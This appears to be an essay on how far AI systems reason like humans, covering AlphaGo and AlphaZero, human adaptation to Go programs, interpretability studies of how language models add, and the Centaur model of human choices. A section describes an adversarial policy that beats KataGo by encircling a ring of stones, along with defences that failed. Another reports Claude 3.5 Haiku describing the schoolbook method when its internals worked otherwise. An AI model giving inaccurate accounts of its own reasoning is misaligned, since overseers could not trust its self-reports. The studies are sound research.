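The AlphaGo Zero paper directly tests what human examples contribute. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict moves in human games, mostly by amateurs, and tested how well both networks predicted professionals' moves. The human-trained network was right 54.3% of the time and the self-play network 49.0%. But the self-play network played much better. Combined with the search, it was beating the human-trained network within 24 hours of starting from random play. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

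Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". But the gap in prediction is only 5.3 percentage points. A network that had never seen a human game chose the same move as a professional about half the time, often with hundreds of legal moves available. Much of what professionals do must therefore follow from the rules of Go, and any person or program that gets good at the game will probably rediscover it.

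Nor were the other 51% of moves all foreign to people. Professionals disagree with one another, and even the human-trained network missed 45.7% of their moves. What the figures do establish is that the two networks chose different moves in at least 5.3% of positions. The true figure is probably higher, since they could also miss the professional's move in different ways. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, was much stronger and agreed with professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%. So greater strength didn't take it further from human play on this measure. (The paper is inconsistent about a related test. Its text says the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but its table gives the self-play network the smaller error.)

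These percentages compare the moves, not how they were chosen. Both networks use the same sequence of calculations, with different parameters, to turn a position into a move, and neither calculation looks much like a person thinking. Search makes the program even less like a person, because it looks ahead on a scale no person can match. The 40-day network had an Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so much of the program's strength comes from search.

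Even so, AlphaZero was in one respect closer to human reasoning than Stockfish, although it learned nothing from people and Stockfish was full of human knowledge. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its network concentrated the search on promising moves, which Silver and colleagues called arguably a more "human-like" approach.

### Openings that self-play found and dropped

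Go players learn many joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. During its three days of training, AlphaGo Zero found at least five that professionals use. After 10 hours it most often played a weak corner move, and after 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common in professional games. It later switched from that version of the invasion to a variation that professionals had not known.

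It also learned in an unusual order. After three hours it played greedily for captures, much like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory. People learn about ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the board, in their first lessons, but it learned them late.

In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings through self-play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tracks how its choices changed during training. After both sides advance the king's pawn two squares, AlphaZero briefly favoured advancing the queen's pawn, then switched to bringing out a knight. Human players also prefer the knight move, so dropping an opening can bring a program's play closer to theirs.

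AlphaZero reached these preferences by a different route, however. It started by treating all 20 possible first moves alike and narrowed to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves, judging by the spread of its network's probabilities. Recorded human play broadened, from the equivalent of barely more than one move before 1800 to just under four in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues are unsure why. The human records are mostly of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner, and its training games contain deliberate randomness.

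Researchers also looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. For each concept, such as king safety or the total value of the pieces, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the network's internal numbers. The probes recovered many concepts fairly accurately, and the relative values AlphaZero placed on the pieces came close to those in chess textbooks. But as AlphaZero got stronger, its representation of threats matched Stockfish's less closely, and the value of the pieces became harder to read from its later layers. Another method found patterns in those layers, most of which remain unexplained. A successful probe also shows only that the network contains the information, which it might use in a way no human player would.

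In the same study, McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared how the networks played the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of over 88%, and the other two gave the alternative over 85%. Identical training methods can therefore produce systems that choose differently, at least where the choice makes little difference to the result.

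### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Lee said that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he had known were right. Professionals soon had their own superhuman programs to study with. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that Go players had adapted their play, and that observing the programs' reasoning processes seemed to help.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman program that learned by self-play, to find the best move in each position and estimate how much worse the player's move was. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100.

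Average move quality had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. These new moves began to come earlier. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of win probability, and new ones by about 1.1. Before the programs arrived, a new move was about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one, but afterwards the gap was less than 0.1. These differences are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

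Players probably learned something more general than the programs' moves, because they improved in ways that memorising those moves can't easily explain. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then nearly every game has reached a position its players have never seen. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice.

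The study can't show that the programs caused all of the change, because they became available to everyone at about the same time and left no comparison group. The scores also came from KataGo, so they would have risen even if players had only learned to favor the moves it rates highly, including any mistaken ones. This matters less for *d* than for the quality of play, since players adopting a program's preferences is one way for its style to become human. But the score doesn't measure style directly, and Shin and colleagues leave open how players' styles changed.

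### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to pass on particular ideas. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects, and the researchers looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

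$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here *v* is the concept, and $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's internal numbers at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising the size of *v* keeps the concept simple. For concepts that AlphaZero uses to avoid something, the inequality reverses.

The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could be taught it from examples. This ruled out 97.6% of the concepts they had found. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

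Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
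| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for results this spread out. The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and describe the study as a proof of concept.

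In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only if that pawn has moved. Strong players know every element of this plan but would rarely combine them, because they learn early not to trade a queen for less valuable pieces.

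*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that such rules of thumb limit which ideas people consider in a position. It also points to differences in aims. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it plays as if its opponent will find the best reply, whereas a person might complicate a drawn position in the hope of a mistake. People also have a reason to win quickly, because they get tired, but AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins. Some of the play that looks alien may therefore be how a person would play with unlimited patience against a perfect opponent.

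Learning of this kind lowers *d*. Suppose 30% of a program's moves follow ideas that no person uses, and each idea accounts for an equal number of moves. If players adopt half of those ideas, *d* falls to 15%. Further training may then produce new ideas and raise *d* again. But people can adopt only part of the program's style. A grandmaster can learn when to consider giving up a queen, but can't learn to check 80,000 positions a second to see whether it works. If the search itself counts as the style, *d* stays at 100% however much people learn.

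### A blind spot in superhuman programs

Mistakes can reveal more about how a player reasons than good moves can. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The program's main strategy is to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger until the stones are lost, although a human amateur could recognize it earlier.

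The attack worked even when KataGo's search made 10 million visits per move, thousands of times more than AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. So KataGo seems to judge the safety of a ring of stones differently from how a person does.

Retraining has only partly fixed this. The KataGo team added examples of the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Self-play may be part of the cause, since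 a program that plays only versions of itself gets little practice against strategies that none of them would try.

### From board games to open-ended work

Go suits self-play because a program can play millions of games, and the rules determine who won each one. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three days. Nobody can try a business plan or a housing policy millions of times, and people may disagree about whether a single attempt worked. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because a computer can check many proofs and run tests on code, and developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models in both fields. The case for a non-human style of reasoning is therefore stronger for work that a computer can check than for work that depends on human judgement.

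Open-ended tasks also have many more acceptable answers. In Go, bad moves lead to losses so reliably that people and programs often choose the same move. A report or a plan can be good in many ways, so machines could develop their own styles. But if people judge the result, training may reward whatever looks familiar to them. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

People would probably also learn more slowly from machines in fields other than games. A Go professional can get a program's estimate of each move in any position within seconds and try out an idea in the next match. An engineer who uses an unusual design from an AI system may wait years to find out whether it was better. Mach
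methods could therefore remain different from human ones for longer, even if they were no harder to understand than those in Go.

The biggest difference is that AlphaGo Zero began with random play, while language models begin with an enormous amount of human writing. A closer parallel is AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then improved through self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues didn't include Master in their comparison of how well networks predict professional moves, so we can't tell from their results how much of its human style survived self-play.

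## How a language model adds two numbers

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many explanations of how to add. Addition is a good test of whether models pick up people's procedures along with their words, because most people learn one written method at school and can describe it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, calculated 36 + 59. The model wrote no intermediate steps, so the whole calculation took place inside the network.

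### An estimate and a last digit

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works out the sum's approximate size and its last digit at the same time, along separate paths. On the first path, a part of the network that responds to adding a number near 57 activates a part for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a part for sums near 92. On the second path, a part that responds to the 9 at the end of 59 activates a part for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a part for sums ending in 5.

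Each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 fits both. The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas its way of adding developed directly as training adjusted the network to improve its predictions.

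The schoolbook method starts with the last digit, because the tens digit depends on whether there is a 1 to carry. Haiku's two paths run in parallel. But the difference can be hard to see from the answers alone. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would Haiku if its estimate came out at 88. The methods also overlap, because Haiku, like many people, has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers.

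### Replacing part of the network

Language models like Haiku have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of up to 30 million "features". They trained it to reproduce the neurons' output while keeping few features active, an average of 235 per token in the largest version for Haiku. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6. For addition, the researchers could check each name against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

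To trace one answer, they hold the attention layers' choices fixed and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active *s* is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Following the largest contributions back from the answer gives a graph of the calculation.

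The graph describes the substitute, and Haiku itself might work differently. To test this, the researchers changed the activity of features inside Haiku. When they reversed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit path failed, the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. That answer is weak evidence of separate paths by itself, because someone who misread 36 as 39 and then carried correctly would also get 98. The evidence is stronger because each path kept working when the researchers disrupted the other. Haiku may have produced the 8 by adding 9 to itself when it lacked the 6. But then, when it lacked the 9, it should have added 6 to itself and answered 92, and it answered 91 instead.

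A test outside arithmetic was more convincing. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also responds to some academic citations, where the model uses a journal's volume number to predict the year of publication. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

The memorised table also has a mathematical explanation. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair of numbers that sums to 5 by adding a separate contribution from each number and becoming active only when the total was above zero. If it were active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals would be above zero, and so would the two added together. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals would also be above zero, and the feature would respond to a pair that sums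 to 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table provides. So some of what looks unfamiliar in Haiku's method follows from what one layer of a network can compute.

This way of tracing leaves a lot unexplained. The largest substitute for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and nobody can interpret the corrections that make up the difference. In a smaller model with 18 layers, a substitute without corrections picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Fixing the attention layers' choices also hides how the network made them. Haiku chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, but the graph couldn't show how it identified that option as correct.

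Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from those successes. This could bias the evidence on *d*, the non-human fraction of machine work. If researchers recognise a procedure more easily when it resembles one of their own, the published cases will make models look more human than they are. Several of those cases do look human. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku first identified Texas and then Austin, although a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found that Haiku had chosen possible rhymes before starting the line.

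### Numbers on a circle

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, represent numbers. Anyone can inspect these models' internal values. In all three, the representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 form a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 10, for example, 36 and 46 share a position.

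A model can then add by turning, as on a clock face. Each hour is 30°, so three hours after ten o'clock is 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock. On two of the helix's circles, 36 + 59 works like this, leaving out full turns:

| Circle | One unit | 36 | 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | 5 |
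| Repeats every 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle of 100 would be enough if the network could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 11° turns 95 into 92. On the circle of 10 they are 36° apart, so the same error is too small to change the digit. The circle of 100 therefore gives an estimate and the circle of 10 gives the last digit, much as in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues make the same connection, though some of their features, such as those for numbers that start with particular digits, don't correspond to any circle.

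To test whether the helix matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the model's internal state for that number with a helix approximation of its state for the right number. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real state, so the helix reproduced about 86% of the effect. For multiplication by 1.5, it reproduced only 66%. The models probably also represent numbers in other ways, which they use for other tasks.

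### Different algorithms for one task

Researchers can study simpler networks more completely. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. A network with ordinary attention learned to add angles, a method they call the Clock. A similar network whose attention could not vary with the input learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

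The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, while the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Doubling either angle gives the position of 1 o'clock, which is the right answer to both sums. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, each method scores a possible answer *c* as follows:

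$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the network gives the right answer a much weaker score for 10 and 3. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right.

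Small changes in a network's width or its use of attention were enough to switch it from one method to the other. This is evidence of variety among AI systems, and checking the answers of fully trained networks that added correctly could not have revealed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, found signs of the Clock in all three of their language models. Whether larger models generally come to share representations is a separate debate.

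The extent of the difference between the Clock and the Pizza is also open to dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single one out. The two networks use the same algorithm at this level of description, but a more detailed description would distinguish them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how neurons carry out the Pizza's doubling step, which Zhong and colleagues had confirmed only by checking the output for every input.

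### The part a model can put into words

Haiku's account of its addition was wrong, but some of what happens inside a model is available for it to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

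$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the network's internal state at layer ℓ and token *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its state at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The researchers can use this average to turn the state at any layer into a list of words that the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

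For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the list for Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A person would go through the same numbers in the same order. When a model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list. Replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such replacements produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

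Most of the processing happens outside these patterns, which account for at most a tenth of the variance in the network's activity. Many tasks don't depend on them. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model processed a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest patterns over many layers cut accuracy to near zero on problems with an unstated intermediate step but barely affected it on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

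This makes models look more like people than the addition circuit does. People, too, can report only a small part of what their brains do, and they rely on that part for deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take the comparison from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a few pieces of information at a time available to many specialised processes. They don't claim the mechanism is the same. In the brain, signals circulate between regions, whereas a language model sends information through its layers once for each token.

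The resemblance is also partly a product of the method, which can only find patterns tied to single tokens in the model's vocabulary. It would either miss a concept that has no word or show it as a scatter of related words. The method also works poorly on small numbers. Replacing one number word with another often failed to change the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside these patterns or just represents them differently. So the model may reach 21, 42 and 49 in the order a person would but add 4 and 17 in an unfamiliar way.

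### Whether people add any differently

Few people use the schoolbook method every time they add in their heads. To add 36 and 59, someone might add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Someone taking a multiple-choice test might estimate the total, check the last digit and pick the option that fits both, which is close to what Haiku does. Since *d* only counts styles that people do not use, Haiku's method arguably doesn't contribute to it, although doing both parts at once for a routine sum is less familiar.

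The comparison is also uneven, because it sets what happens inside a model against what people say they do. A person who recalls that 6 and 9 make 15 doesn't know how their brain produced that answer. The brain might well have estimated the size of the sum.

A wrong explanation doesn't make a reasoner non-human either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by citing plausible causes. Haiku's explanation seems similar, since it is the usual account of how people add. But Nisbett and Wilson's examples are mostly judgements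 and choices, whereas someone who has just added two numbers column by column on paper can usually say correctly that they did so.

As with binary multiplication, whether Haiku's method counts as different from a person's depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), distinguished what a system computes, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. At the first level, Haiku and a schoolchild are the same, because both add. At the third, every chip differs from every brain, so *d* would be 1 even for a perfect emulation of a human brain. The question is open only at the second level, and the Clock and the Pizza show that this level contains several levels of its own.

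One way to choose among them is to ask which differences predict different mistakes. The Clock and the Pizza count as different because only the Pizza is less accurate on numbers on opposite sides of the circle. People who use the schoolbook method should make more mistakes on sums with a carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit should go wrong when the estimate is off by more than 5, whether or not there is a carry, and its wrong answers should tend to be off by exactly 10. To find out whether models and people differ in this way, researchers need records of both doing the same tasks, including their mistakes.

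## Centaur and the test of whether models reason as people do

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They built its training dataset, Psych-101, from 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. If Centaur can predict what people do, including their mistakes, it might be reasoning as they do.

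Many of the experiments are simple games. In a two-armed bandit, for example, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and must balance trying both against sticking with the one that seems better. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text. Each transcript begins with the instructions, then lists everything one participant saw, chose and won.

### Training and scoring

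Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. The researchers left Llama's own parameters fixed and used a technique called QLoRA to add new ones, amounting to 0.15% of the original number. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input **X** by a matrix **W**, the same layer of Centaur computes

$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{W} + \alpha\,\mathbf{X}\mathbf{L}_1\mathbf{L}_2$$

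Training adjusted only the two narrow matrices $\mathbf{L}_1$ and $\mathbf{L}_2$, and α scales their effect. Training counted only errors on the tokens that recorded a participant's choice. One pass through the data took about five days on a single chip.

The researchers scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Lower scores are better. A model that is certain and right scores 0, and one that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. The main test used the 10% of participants left out of training. It compared Centaur with Llama itself and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. The researchers fitted these 14 models to the training participants' data too.

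| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Centaur's lead is moderate, but it beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

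The other three tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. Centaur's lead was largest on the bandit with three machines, partly because the cognitive model it was compared with was weak. The researchers had fitted that model to a task with two machines, and it scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 it would have got by guessing. Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical reasoning, and the researchers had no suitable cognitive model for the logical reasoning test.

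In all these tests, Centaur's input included the participant's earlier choices. Behaving like a person is harder without them, so the researchers also had Centaur play some games by itself. On one bandit task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it tried uncertain options about as often as they did. Many language models don't explore in this way. In another experiment, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but it predicted an artificial player's moves with only 35% accuracy. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

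Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who did not work on Centaur, called the model "pretty impressive" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. He thought it was the first model to do all these kinds of tasks just as a human subject would.

### Predictions without the instructions

Other researchers suspected that Centaur was predicting choices without working out what the tasks were. Xie and Zhu argued this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after finding that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when crucial information was missing from the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further. They took the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best and altered the transcripts in three ways:

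- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a string of letters.

Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false order. With only the letters, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

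The false order is a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, not to obey instructions itself. If a transcript opens with an order to press J and the participant keeps pressing other keys, the sensible prediction, for a person as well as for Centaur, is that the participant will keep ignoring the order.

The string of letters is better evidence, because someone who has pressed J nine times out of ten will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without knowing what J means. Some of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models could therefore come from habits that those models leave out. But Centaur predicted people's choices best on all four tasks when the text was intact, so it must also use some of the text's content.

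Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute similarly said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the broader programme was "not refuted", but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the criticism but had received no response when it published. In BBC Science Focus' *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Marcel Binz accepted that there are "no guarantees" for completely new experiments, so for now researchers have to check each case.

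### Memory and speed

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur with his colleagues and called it "absurd" as a model of the mind. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a Science news report, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways.

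A large memory doesn't by itself make a style of reasoning non-human. Anyone with a notebook can reproduce 256 digits, and a language model's context works rather like a notebook. But limits on memory also affect which procedures people use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people planned less and relied more on simple learning from rewards when they had to hold other information in mind. Centaur can imitate the resulting choices without having the memory limit that causes them, so it might fail to predict people whose memory is under unusual strain.

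Language models do have limits. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 leading models were nearly perfect at repeating digits in order, but their accuracy collapsed when they had to reverse them. People also find reversal harder, though they usually lose only a digit or two. The paper suggests that in both people and models, items interfere with one another when they have to be rearranged, so the difficulty could have a common source.

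Speed is harder to compare, because the time a model takes depends on its hardware. Binz and colleagues used an indirect measure based on Hick's law, which holds that people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with probabilities of 90% and 10% has 0.47 bits. Regressions using Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variance in nearly 4 million human response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models' entropies and 75% for Llama's.

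Da Pelo and colleagues object that entropy contains no information beyond the choice probabilities, which Centaur had learned to match to people's choices. They are right that the result doesn't show how Centaur's processing unfolds over time, but it does show that Centaur is less certain about the choices that people make slowly. Binz told BBC Science Focus that his team plans to add processes known from human cognition, including specific types of memory, forgetting and planning.

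### The same choices from different procedures

The two-step task, one of the experiments in Psych-101, was designed to separate two procedures that often lead to the same choice. The participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure.

Someone could learn from rewards alone. In a simplified version of this procedure, the value *Q* of the chosen rocket *a* moves towards the reward *r*, which is 1 for treasure and 0 for nothing:

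$$Q_{\text{new}}(a) = Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$$

Here α is the speed of learning. Someone else could plan, by working out the value of each rocket from the planets *s* it might reach:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{s} T(a,s)\,V(s)$$

where *T* is the probability of reaching a planet and *V* is how good that planet is. If the planets are worth 0.8 and 0.3, the rocket that usually flies to the better one is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the other is worth 0.45.

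Suppose the first rocket makes one of its unusual trips and the participant finds treasure. The reward learner now favours the first rocket, but the planner favours the second, which usually flies to the planet where the treasure was. When treasure follows an ordinary trip, both favour the same rocket. Ordinary trips make up about 70% of trials, so psychologists have to distinguish the two procedures by what people do after the unusual ones.

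People's play ranges from pure reward learning to pure planning, and so did Centaur's when it played by itself. But Centaur might use neither procedure. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that its parameters stay fixed while it plays, and that nothing in its design explicitly multiplies *T* by *V*. Centaur could still use either procedure, because a network can keep running totals in its internal state and do calculations that nobody designed, as the language models that add numbers on a helix do. To find out, someone would have to trace how Centaur makes its choices.

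In a clearer example, Binz and colleagues analysed an experiment in which participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They found a one-line formula that predicts these choices by combining two rules: count the positive ratings, and trust the most reliable expert who prefers one product. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. The formula and Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters, predicted people's choices about equally well, but their calculations have almost nothing in common.

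A model can make valuable predictions without resembling the process it predicts. Musslick (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. He does not think Centaur can yet reliably simulate participants or accurately model cognition.

Comparisons with the brain have a similar problem. Centaur's internal numbers predicted brain activity during the two-step task better than Llama's, although its training included no brain scans. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that such a match can arise because the model and the participants are doing the same task. When people read simple sentences, Centaur's improvement over Llama in predicting their brain activity was barely detectable.

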